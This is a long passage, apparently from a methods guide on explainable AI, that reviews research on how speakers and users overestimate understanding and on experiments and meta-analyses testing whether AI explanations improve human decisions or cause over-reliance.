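"Angela shot the man with the gun" can mean that Angela had the gun or that the man did. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, gave sentences like this to 40 pairs of people, mostly students. In each pair, one person read 16 sentences aloud, trying to convey a meaning the researchers had specified, and the other guessed the intended meaning. After each sentence, the speaker turned away to avoid getting hints from the listener's face, and judged whether the listener had understood. Speakers knew from the start that the sentences were ambiguous.

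They still thought listeners had understood 72% of the sentences, when the true figure was 61%. The table breaks this down per 100 sentences, using percentages from press reports of the study.

| | Listener understood | Listener misunderstood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker thought the listener understood | 54 | 18 | 72 |
| Speaker thought the listener misunderstood | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

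Speakers missed 46% of the misunderstandings (18 of 39) but wrongly suspected a misunderstanding in only about 12% of the sentences that listeners had understood. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, and the University of Chicago's news office both describe the 46% as how often speakers were wrong when they thought they had been understood, but according to the table, that rate was 25% (18 of 72).

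Listeners were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood, so a speaker would have learned little by asking "Did you get that?" A hospital that asks radiologists whether a heat map was clear may likewise learn little about whether they understood it.

In a second experiment, 37 other people listened to recordings of the speakers. Like the speakers, these overhearers knew the intended meanings, and they guessed what each listener had understood. Their average estimate was 56%, slightly below the true figure.

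### Friends and spouses

In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) tested whether people judge how well a listener understands them more accurately when they know the listener well. They recruited 24 married couples, who had been together for 14 years on average. Two couples at a time sat in a circle, facing away from each other, and one person spoke ten ambiguous phrases. "What have you been up to?", for example, could express suspicion of an affair, annoyance at a late arrival, friendly interest or a hunch about a surprise party. The speaker's spouse and the two strangers heard the same performance, and each chose one of four meanings for each phrase. The speaker then guessed how many phrases each of them had understood.

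Speakers expected their spouses to do better than the strangers, but the spouses' scores were not significantly higher. On a scale from 0 to 10, speakers rated their confidence at 6.27 with their spouse and 5.00 with strangers, and listeners rated theirs at 6.17 and 5.18. Neither the speakers' nor the listeners' confidence correlated with accuracy. The analysis covered only 12 sessions, so it could have missed a small advantage for spouses. In a similar experiment with 60 students, friends did slightly better than strangers (p = 0.09), but by much less than the speakers expected.

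Another experiment by the same team suggests why closeness has this effect. A "director" told a partner to move objects around a grid of shelves, some of which the director couldn't see into. When the director said "the mouse", meaning a computer mouse, the partner could also see a toy mouse that was hidden from the director. Partners looked at the toy about equally often with friends (63%) and strangers (65%), but with friends they were slower to correct themselves and grabbed the wrong object more often (24% of trials, compared with 15% with strangers). Savitsky and colleagues conclude that people start from their own point of view and put less effort into correcting it when they assume the other person shares it. Developers who test an explanation on their own teammates risk doing the same.

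### Handing over patients

*Interns Overestimate the Effectiveness of Their Hand-off Communication* (Chang, Arora and colleagues, 2010) examines communication in professional work rather than ambiguous phrases in a laboratory. The study followed first-year doctors at a children's hospital in Chicago handing over patients at the end of a shift. Immediately after the handoff, the departing doctor predicted what the arriving doctor would list as the most important information about each patient. The arriving doctor made that list about an hour and a half after the handoff began. Both could consult the written notes.

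For 60% of the 72 patients analyzed, the item that the departing doctor expected to come first did not come first on the arriving doctor's list. Two doctors can know the same facts and rank them differently, so this figure doesn't measure how much key information was lost, though it is often quoted that way. For 40% of patients, the arriving doctor didn't mention the item at all. This is a better measure of loss, though some of these doctors may have known the fact and thought it unimportant.

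The arriving doctors rated how well the handoff had prepared them at 8.8 out of 10, higher than the 8.0 the departing doctors had predicted. The handoffs took place under good conditions, in a dedicated room with senior doctors present. The doctors showed no sign of communicating better as they gained experience over the year.

Doctors successfully communicated 65% of tasks and 69% of instructions about what to do if something happened, but only 38% of background facts. The study covered a small group of doctors at one hospital, but the result suggests an experiment on explanations. A radiologist may remember an instruction such as "If the heat map centers on a metal token, disregard the flag" better than a background fact such as "The network was trained on images from two hospitals".

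### Without a shared language

Lau, Geipel and colleagues (2022), in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether the overestimation would disappear when understanding was obviously unlikely. In 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, one person spoke 12 ambiguous phrases and the other chose the meaning of each from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Then 120 Americans who knew no Chinese heard the recordings and made the same choices. Speakers estimated how well each group of listeners would do.

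| Listeners | Actually right | Listeners' own estimate | Speakers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 44% | 85% | 70% |
| American | 35% | 65% | 50% |

The Americans had some reason for their confidence, because they had English translations of the phrases and the possible meanings and only had to judge the tone of voice. They did better than chance, but they still overestimated their performance by 30 points, and the speakers overestimated it by 15.

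Part of the gap may come from how the researchers asked. After each phrase, listeners said yes or no to whether they had chosen correctly, and the share of yeses was taken as their estimate of their own accuracy. A listener who is 60% sure of every choice and right 60% of the time judges their own ability accurately, but would still say yes every time, so the study would record an overestimate of 40 percentage points.

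This can't be the whole explanation. Anyone who says yes only when they are probably right should be right in more than half of those cases, but the American listeners were right in only 38% and the Chinese listeners in 46%. The married speakers in the study by Savitsky and colleagues estimated a total instead, and they overestimated too. A researcher who tests explanations should also ask users for a numerical estimate.

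A little real understanding can make people overestimate themselves more. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) played ambiguous sentences in Spanish or a Chinese dialect to 116 Italians who spoke neither, again with written translations. The Italians were right 40% of the time with Spanish and 26%, about what guessing would achieve, with the dialect. They thought they were right 80% and 54% of the time, so they overestimated themselves by 40 points with Spanish and 28 with the dialect. The pattern was reversed among 296 Mandarin speakers, who overestimated themselves by 53 points with the dialect and 45 with Spanish, although they were no more accurate with the dialect.

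Ren and colleagues found that confidence statistically accounted for the effect of a familiar language, but this adds little because confidence in an answer is almost the same thing as belief that it is right. The effect itself matters more here because many explanations of AI systems give users a partial understanding in familiar terms. For example, a radiologist recognizes every structure under a heat map, and that familiarity could make the network's reasoning seem clearer than it is. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over from languages to heat maps, but this would be easy to test.

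### Why people overestimate

The most common explanation is egocentrism, the tendency to judge what others know from one's own point of view. A special case is the curse of knowledge, in which people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. For example, someone who says "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", and means that the man is on the bicycle, hears a clear pause after "woman" that the listener may not hear.

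Knowing the intended meaning doesn't fully explain the speakers' overestimation, because the overhearers knew it too and overestimated less. Keysar and Henly therefore proposed that speaking itself contributes. Speakers know which pauses and stresses they used, and may overestimate how much these help the listener. Speaking also takes mental effort, which leaves less for considering the listener's position. Keysar compared speakers to lottery players who prefer numbers they picked themselves, as if choosing them improved the odds. The experiment doesn't show which of these mechanisms is responsible for the difference between speakers and overhearers.

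None of them explains why listeners also overestimate their understanding, because listeners don't know the intended meaning and haven't tried to express it. Lau and colleagues suggest that people pay too little attention to conditions that make understanding unlikely, and that they seldom find out when they were wrong. Ren and colleagues add that listeners may stop considering other meanings once they have settled on one.

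Someone who designs a heat map to explain an AI system is in the same position as the speaker in the overhearer study, and is probably a poor judge of how clear the map is. A colleague who knows what the map is supposed to show but didn't help make it may be a better judge, but neither person's judgment can replace a test with users.

### Doubts about these findings

The evidence for the curse of knowledge is weaker than its fame suggests. In one experiment, adults who knew where an object was hidden had to predict where someone with a false belief would look for it. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated it in seven large experiments and estimated the effect at less than half its original size. FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another replication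 attempt, which failed. These results cast doubt on one explanation of the speakers' overestimation, but not on the overestimation itself, because no one speaks in this task.

Several experiments have found this overestimation, but Boaz Keysar is an author of all five of the main studies described above, including the one on handoffs. Kruger and colleagues found a similar effect with sarcastic e-mails in 2005. More replications by independent teams would help.

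The overestimation could also be purely statistical. People's estimates of their own performance are imprecise and tend toward the middle, so they are too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. Native Spanish speakers were right only 42% of the time with the Spanish recordings, which left more room to overestimate than to underestimate. Ren and colleagues accept that this could explain why native speakers overestimated. But if it also explained the Italians' results, the Italians should have overestimated more with the dialect, which was harder for them. Instead, they overestimated more with Spanish.

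The researchers also chose their phrases to be ambiguous, and listeners couldn't ask questions. People do better in ordinary communication. In *I get u*, Pollmann and Roos (2025) collected real text messages and e-mails and asked senders how positive or negative they had meant each one to be. The ratings of 347 people who received texts and 361 who received e-mails matched the senders' ratings very well, and how close the sender and recipient were made no detectable difference. Pollmann and Roos didn't ask people how well they thought they had understood, so their results don't contradict the other studies. They do show that people who know each other don't normally misunderstand each other's written messages.

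An explanation of a deep network is more like the laboratory task than a text message from a friend. It is usually one-way and about an unfamiliar subject, and users can't ask a heat map for clarification.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

*The misunderstood limits of folk science* (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002) described a different kind of overestimation. People rated how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and locks, tried to write a step-by-step explanation of how some of the devices worked, and then rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. The researchers called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It specifically concerns mechanisms, and ratings fell much less when the topic was a fact, a procedure such as a recipe, or the plot of a film.

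In the speaker-listener experiments, the right answer is what another person meant, whereas here it is how something works. Someone who receives an explanation of a network can be wrong about either. A radiologist might misread a heat map by taking red to mean severe disease, when it means a large effect on the score. Another might read the map correctly but wrongly believe that they know how the network recognizes pneumonia. Researchers can check for the first error by asking what the map means, and for the second by asking radiologists to predict the network's output on new X-rays.

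Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people lower their ratings of their own understanding even after they explain something unrelated. Trying to explain a zipper may make people feel less knowledgeable in general, whether or not it reveals a particular gap. A fall in ratings therefore doesn't measure how much someone had overestimated their understanding, so the researcher needs a test with right and wrong answers.

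### What users of AI think they understand

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people without technical training. In a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107, participants used SHAP explanations in a spreadsheet-like display to work out how a model behaved. Each explanation covered a single prediction, so they had to infer the general pattern themselves. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it. Given the result by Meyers and colleagues, part of that drop may have been a general loss of confidence.

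Technical training doesn't remove the problem. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists felt confident about similar charts but missed most of the planted faults.

People can overestimate their understanding when they infer things that an explanation doesn't specify. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people some questions whose answers were in an explanation and others about things it left unspecified. The study compared four formats: a description of the model's structure, a chart of its decision boundaries, a counterfactual and a ranking of feature importance. The charts and importance rankings were the easiest to understand, but people were also especially likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. Participants' confidence was well calibrated on what the explanations contained, but they were overconfident when they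 drew conclusions that the explanations didn't support.

When a ranking puts "age" first, a user may overestimate what it shows and conclude that older people get higher scores, that age matters equally for everyone, or that a person five years younger would have got a different result. The ranking implies none of these. A test that covers only what the explanation does show would miss these errors and give the easiest formats the best results.

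Explanations can also mislead people about what a system can do. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), Sieker, Junker and colleagues used a system that answers questions about images and explains its answers. For some participants, the system received the images in grayscale, which removed the color information. Explanations generally made the system seem more competent, regardless of how well it performed, although the team had expected them to help people notice this weakness.

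Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with language models in *What large language models know and what people think they know*. People saw a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People here misjudged the model's knowledge rather than their own understanding, but part of understanding a model is knowing when it is likely to be wrong.

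More recent experiments suggest the same about text that models write about their own answers. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations made participants much more confident about predicting the model but hardly more accurate. In a study by Levy and colleagues, readers often agreed with each other on a wrong account of how the steps in a model's reasoning were connected. People seem to assume that each step led to the next because the text reads that way.

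Users can also overestimate how well a model understands *them*. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, showed 327 students in German-speaking countries short scenes with a voice chatbot. In one, a chatbot tells a student that the cafeteria is still open. The student walks there, finds the doors locked and says, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The chatbot has no information about the locked doors, and the recorded voice is neutral. Participants still tended to expect the chatbot to notice the sarcasm and apologize. Inexperience is unlikely to explain this, since about two thirds of them had extensive or very extensive experience with chatbots.

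The participants judged imaginary conversations, so the study doesn't show how they would act in their own. But people who ask a chatbot to explain its answers could make the same mistake. A doctor who asks "Why did you say that?" may have one sentence in mind, receive an explanation of another, and take it as the answer.

### A procedure

The following test measures how far users overestimate their understanding of a model. It adds two questions to a forward simulation test.

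1. **Ask for an estimate before the test.** After participants have studied the explanations, the researcher describes the test and asks, "Of 20 new X-rays, for how many will you correctly predict whether the network flags them?" The researcher should mention that guessing would get about 10 right. A rating such as 5 out of 7 won't do, because nobody can subtract a test score from it.
2. **Give the test,** without saying which answers are right.
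3. **Ask for a second estimate.** "How many of the 20 do you think you got right?"
4. **Calculate the gap,** which is the estimate minus the actual score, before and after the test. The researcher does the same for a control group that saw the same training cases without explanations, and reports the scores as well as the gaps.

Suppose radiologists take this test with and without heat maps, and the average results are as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

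| | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without heat maps | 13 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| With heat maps | 17 | 13 | 15 | 4 | 2 |

The heat maps increased the number of X-rays the radiologists predicted correctly by 1 in 20, but increased the number they expected to predict correctly by 4 in 20. Overestimation therefore rose by 3 X-rays in 20, or 15 percentage points.

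Taking the test made the radiologists' estimates more accurate, and the gap with heat maps fell from 4 to 2. But nobody in the hospital takes a test before using the heat maps, so the first gap better indicates how much radiologists will overestimate their understanding when they start work. A study that collects estimates only after the test will understate the problem.

The gap between one person's estimated and actual scores means little, because chance affects the actual score. A radiologist who would get 12 right on average will score from 10 to 14 about three quarters of the time. For the same reason, the researcher should compare whole groups rather than pick out the lowest scorers and report how overconfident they were. Some of the lowest scorers were merely unlucky, and bad luck lowers the score without changing the estimate made beforehand.

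Averages can also hide errors. If half of the participants estimate 5 too many and the other half 5 too few, the average gap is zero even though everyone is badly wrong. So the researcher should also report how many people were off by more than, say, 3 in each direction.

It also helps to ask participants how sure they are of each prediction. Suppose a radiologist is 65% sure on average, both when right and when wrong, and gets 65% right. The gap between average confidence and accuracy is zero, but the radiologist can't use confidence to decide which predictions to double-check. Lau and colleagues found that Chinese listeners' confidence was similarly uninformative, with an average correlation of only 0.17 with their accuracy.

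With little extra effort, the researcher can add two checks. The first is a few questions that the explanation can't answer, such as whether the network would still flag the X-ray if the highlighted shadow were smaller, with "The heat map doesn't show this" among the options. Someone who confidently answers yes or no has read too much into the map. The second is to have the heat map's designers predict the users' average score before the test. If they predict 17 and the users get 13, the designers have overestimated how well they communicated, just as the speakers did.

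### What might reduce the gap

The obvious way to correct overestimation is to ask users to explain the model back. This probably makes them more modest about their understanding, but it may not improve that understanding. If explaining something unrelated also lowers their ratings, the exercise may just make them more cautious in general, equally about what they have understood and what they haven't. A radiologist who becomes less sure of everything could start to reject correct flags.

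A more ambitious claim about this method has not held up. A 2013 study by Fernbach and colleagues reported that people became more politically moderate after trying to explain how policies they supported would work. FORRT's *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* covers three failed attempts to replicate this and lists a 2023 study in which people who set out their understanding held more extreme positions. Making people aware of gaps in their understanding doesn't necessarily change what they do.

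Asking users to explain back what they were told works better for detecting misunderstanding than for reducing their overconfidence, provided that the listener knows the answer. Even then, a user who repeats the right words may still have misunderstood them. Lau and colleagues describe a customer named Y. Bassok, whose travel agent asked for his first initial and last name. She heard "Y" as "why", so he explained that it was his initial and then spelled out his surname. The agent took the last two letters, O and K, to mean that he had finished, and issued a ticket to Y. Bass. Reading the booking back to him would have exposed the error. The equivalent check for a heat map is to ask the radiologist to apply the explanation to a new X-ray, which is harder to do by repeating a phrase.

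Feedback on results addresses the cause more directly, since people can't correct misunderstandings they never learn about. The speakers and listeners in the laboratory received none, and the young doctors, who could rarely compare what they had said with what a colleague had taken in, didn't improve over the year. Radiologists often learn the true diagnosis late or never, but feedback about the *network* can be immediate. Training software could show an X-ray, have the radiologist predict whether the network will flag it, and then reveal the output. After 50 cases, the radiologist would know fairly well how accurately they can predict it. Feedback doesn't fully solve the problem, however. Participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment had 20 rounds of it, and over a third of those with the worst heat maps still felt that they understood the system.

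People who write explanations can try to see them as a recipient would. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which Kruger and colleagues had people read their own sarcastic e-mails aloud in a neutral tone before sending them. This made the senders better at judging how likely recipients were to miss the sarcasm. In another experiment, people overestimated how funny a joke would seem in an e-mail, and did so even more after watching a performance of it. A designer can do something similar to the neutral reading by looking at a heat map from an unfamiliar case, without its title or color key, and writing down what it shows.

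Another approach is to add a second explanation that supplies what the first leaves out, such as a counterfactual beside a heat map. There is little evidence that such combinations help. Most of the students who could explore Lakkaraju and Bastani's biased bail model through different explanations distrusted it, but there were only six such students. Hase and Bansal's combination of four explanations didn't clearly help anyone predict a model's output. And if longer explanations make people more confident regardless of quality, a second explanation could make users overestimate their understanding even more. It is easier to start by adding a single sentence under the map, such as "This shows which parts of the image the network used, not what it detected there."

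The most promising result for language models comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who reworded explanations to reflect how confident the model was in each answer. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This remedy doesn't require users to understand the model any better, but it works only if the model's confidence is a good indicator of whether its answers are right.

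## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, a researcher has to have people make decisions with and without it and count their mistakes. Testing their understanding of the model is not enough, because a radiologist may overestimate how well they understand the pneumonia network and still diagnose patients better with its help, or may be able to predict its output without diagnosing any better.

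### Three groups of people

The smallest adequate experiment randomly divides people into three groups (arms). One group decides alone, another sees the model's advice, and the third sees the advice and an explanation. Everyone judges cases for which the researcher knows the right answer. The effect of the explanation is the difference in accuracy between the last two groups.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had people judge the fat content of meals from photos. People who decided alone were right 46% of the time, people with advice 68%, and people with advice and explanations 74%. The explanations therefore added 6 percentage points. Without the advice-only group, they would have seemed to add 28, because the 22 points gained from the advice would have been counted as part of their effect.

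The middle group should see everything users would have without the explanation. For the pneumonia heat map, this includes the network's confidence score, because the radiologists in the use statement already have it. Otherwise the heat map could get credit for an improvement that the score alone would have produced. A fourth group can receive placebo explanations, since random highlights helped people almost as much as real ones in the fake hotel review experiment described earlier.

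The researcher should also report how accurate the model is on its own, which takes no extra participants. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight experiments in which explanations had apparently helped people, and in all eight the model alone did better than the people it was helping. In one, people told real hotel reviews from fake ones with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with advice and explanations from the model, but the model's own accuracy was 87.0%. When a model is that much better than its users, anything that persuades them to agree with it will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them notice its mistakes. The experiment with meals has the same weakness. Its AI was right 75% of the time, so people could have matched the group with explanations by always following the advice.

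### Good and bad changes of mind

To see how people use advice, researchers usually have each person answer alone first, then see the advice, with or without an explanation, and give a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this procedure. Cases where the first answer and the advice disagree are the informative ones.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Result |
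|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct refusal |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

When a person's first answer already matches the advice and they stick with it, it is hard to tell whether they are following the advice or their own judgment.

Two rates summarize the table. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the model's answer when they were initially wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were initially right and the model was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%.

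Suppose radiologists judge 100 X-rays. At first, they and the network are both right on 50 and both wrong on 8. On 30 the radiologists are wrong and the network is right, and on 12 it is the other way round. Some radiologists then see only the network's advice, while others also see an explanation. (The numbers are invented, and the radiologists never change an answer that the network agrees with.)

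| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switches, out of 30 | 18 (60%) | 24 (80%) |
| Correct refusals, out of 12 | 6 (50%) | 3 (25%) |
| Right final answers, out of 100 | 74 | 77 |

With the explanation, the radiologists make six more correct switches and three fewer correct refusals, so accuracy improves by three cases. But they now abandon a right answer for wrong advice nine times instead of six. The explanation would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy and a failure in one that reported only over-reliance. If a study reported only the total number of switches, which rose from 24 to 33 of the 42 disagreements, readers could not tell whether the change was good or bad.

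The radiologists got 62 right on their own, and the network got 80 right, so they would have done even better by always accepting the network's advice. The explanation led them to accept the advice more often, but it didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

Whether the explanation improves accuracy overall depends partly on how often the network is right when it and the radiologist disagree. At a hospital where the network performs worse, the numbers might be reversed, with 12 cases in which only the network is right and 30 in which only the radiologist is. If radiologists reacted to the explanation in the same way, the change in accuracy would be 12 × 0.20 − 30 × 0.25 = −5.1, or about five fewer right answers per 100 cases.

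It also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the use statement, radiologists judge only X-rays that the network has flagged, so over-reliance means reporting pneumonia in a patient who doesn't have it, and under-reliance means dismissing a true case. The statement's separate limits on wrong reports and missed cases therefore limit over-reliance and under-reliance.

Asking people for a first answer can change how they decide. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. If radiologists at work see the network's flag together with the X-ray, a test that makes them decide first may underestimate their over-reliance. The researcher can instead show the advice from the start and compare the results with those of the group without advice. If 40% of unaided radiologists make a certain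 mistake, and 70% make it when the network's advice contains the same mistake, the advice is responsible for the extra 30 percentage points.

### When a prediction test and a decision test disagree

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether explanations that do well in prediction tests, or that people prefer, also lead to better decisions. They used 24 photos of meals and asked participants whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. They simulated the AI by writing its answers, and made six of the 24 wrong.

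They also wrote two kinds of explanation. Example-based explanations showed four other meals that the AI supposedly considered similar, and rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients it had supposedly recognized. Everyone who received explanations saw one kind for half the photos and the other for the rest.

In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the true answer and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. 62% preferred the AI that gave examples, and 58% trusted it more.

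In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with explained advice. This time, most preferred the AI that listed ingredients (63%), trusted it more (65%) and found it more helpful (68%). When the advice was right, people were about equally accurate with either kind of explanation (78% with examples and 81% with ingredients). When the advice was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with examples but only 48% of the time with ingredients (p = 0.01). Most people preferred the kind of explanation with which they were more likely to accept wrong advice. A design team would have had no reason to choose one kind over the other based on the accuracy scores from the prediction experiment.

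The researchers suggest this is because a prediction test forces people to study the explanations, whereas people making a decision can ignore them. Participants in the prediction experiment found the ingredient lists more mentally demanding, and those in the decision experiment may have avoided that effort by accepting the advice.

A third study supports this idea. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, results closer to those of the prediction experiment than the decision experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made people examine explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. The group was small, but the possibility matters because researchers often use this method. Thinking aloud is a good way to find out how people misread an explanation, but it may overstate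 how carefully they normally read one.

The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Still, the simulated AI's mistakes were probably easier to catch than a real network's would be. In one case, it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error anyone could see by comparing the photos. The heat maps that Chapagai and colleagues studied barely indicated whether the network was right.

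The 6-point gain over advice alone is also less certain than it looks, because only 19 people received advice without explanations. The reported significance (p = 0.02) seems to come from treating about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent.

### Do explanations cause over-reliance?

For their experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks and cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that blindly following the AI would not improve people's accuracy. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. Each group had about 100 people, and the comparison group saw the AI's advice and its confidence.

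For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most affected the AI's output. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote one or two sentences supporting the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

On all three tasks, people given the AI's advice and confidence scores did better than unaided people or the AI alone. For beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. Adding explanations made no significant difference on any task, and accuracy on beer reviews was 88% with them. Highlights chosen by a researcher instead of by LIME didn't clearly help either.

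As in the X-ray example, these averages combined opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions, but on the book reviews the highlights improved accuracy by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious, so people learned to be wary.

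The researchers also tried explanations supporting both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain advice less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. To be more accurate, people who doubt the AI's answer also have to find the right one.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is not inevitable, because people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They think earlier experiments found no such effect because checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the problem. For example, checking an explanation of an answer about a text may require reading the whole text anyway.

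"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports five experiments in which 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the task was easy, explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong advice. When it was harder, people given explanations accepted wrong advice less often than people given advice alone. They accepted it even less often when the explanations were easier to check or when right answers paid more.

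Mazes are an ideal case for this argument because following a proposed route is much easier than finding one, and a route that runs into a wall is plainly wrong. Highlighted words in a review are quick to look at, but they don't settle whether the review is positive. The two teams' findings are therefore compatible. An explanation's value depends on how easily it lets people check the *answer*, and an explanation that is easy to read may not help them do that.

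The same idea fits the experiment with meals, since comparing a few photos takes less effort than estimating fat from a list of ingredients. But the idea doesn't explain why highlights helped people catch the AI's mistakes on book reviews but not on beer reviews, which take about the same effort to check. How obvious the mistakes are probably matters too.

A heat map could meet this standard by highlighting a small shadow, so that a radiologist can look there and judge whether it is pneumonia. A map that covers half a lung could fail, because the radiologist has little to check and may simply take it as a sign that the network looked at the right organ.

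### Explanations from language models

A language model can answer follow-up questions, which might help users find the explanation they need. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants gave a first answer, saw advice from a model that was right 70% of the time, and gave a final answer.

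One group saw only the advice. Another could also explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including SHAP and counterfactuals. Two groups received the same explanations through a scripted chat, and in one of these groups the chat steered people toward the features they had considered important. The last group could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which ran the explanation methods and described the results.

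| Group | Final accuracy | Correct switches | Correct refusals | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat with steering | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. All four groups with explanations were significantly worse at rejecting wrong advice than the group with advice alone, and the GPT-4 group was also significantly worse at this than the dashboard group. Only the group with the ordinary scripted chat made significantly more correct switches than the group with advice alone. People who talked to GPT-4 spent almost three times as long as those with advice alone and were about as accurate.

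Laziness alone doesn't easily explain these results. People in the chat groups spent extra time with the explanations, partly because they had to request at least two for each application, but they still accepted more wrong advice. He and colleagues suspect that the illusion of explanatory depth made people less likely to question the model. The explanations also described only how the model had reached its output, which doesn't show whether an applicant will repay.

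With only ten applications each, most people had few disagreements with the model, so the rates for individuals are very imprecise. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their study plan. GPT-4 was explaining a different model's output, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when a language model explains its own answers.

Cited sources may work differently from explanations, because a source gives the user something to check the answer against. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, a link should reduce over-reliance when it leads straight to a short passage that settles the question. A link to a 40-page report probably won't, because few people will read it. Users who never open the link may still trust the answer more because it has a source. An experiment on sources should therefore record who opens them and include some sources that don't support the answer.

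### What the experiments show together

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To put different tasks on one scale, researchers calculate an effect size by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. In the loan experiment, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was between 9 and 13 percentage points, so an effect size of 0.1 would be a difference of about one percentage point.

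*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles in which people chose between fixed answers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered nine, and their results agree closely.

| Comparison | Schemmer and colleagues, 9 articles | Haag, 27 articles |
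|---|---|---|
| Explained advice and no help | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Explained advice and advice alone | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.09 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. Haag's estimate of what explanations add is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16, but it is small and may still be too high.

Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, researchers did not describe how they had assigned people to groups or excluded participants afterwards. The estimated benefit of adding explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the four with a high risk. Without those four, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

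An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.09, compared with about 60 for an effect of 0.52. If an experiment with 100 people per group finds no benefit, that is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Calculating the possible gain in advance, as described earlier, can show whether a much larger effect is possible.

Some explanations may have a large effect even though the average is small. From the nine articles, Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. Haag couldn't attribute such differences to the kind of explanation, because the average effects of feature attribution (0.11), examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02) did not differ significantly. Both analyses measured only accuracy, so an explanation that increased correct switches and over-reliance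 equally would have counted as having no effect.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.23). Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to either result.

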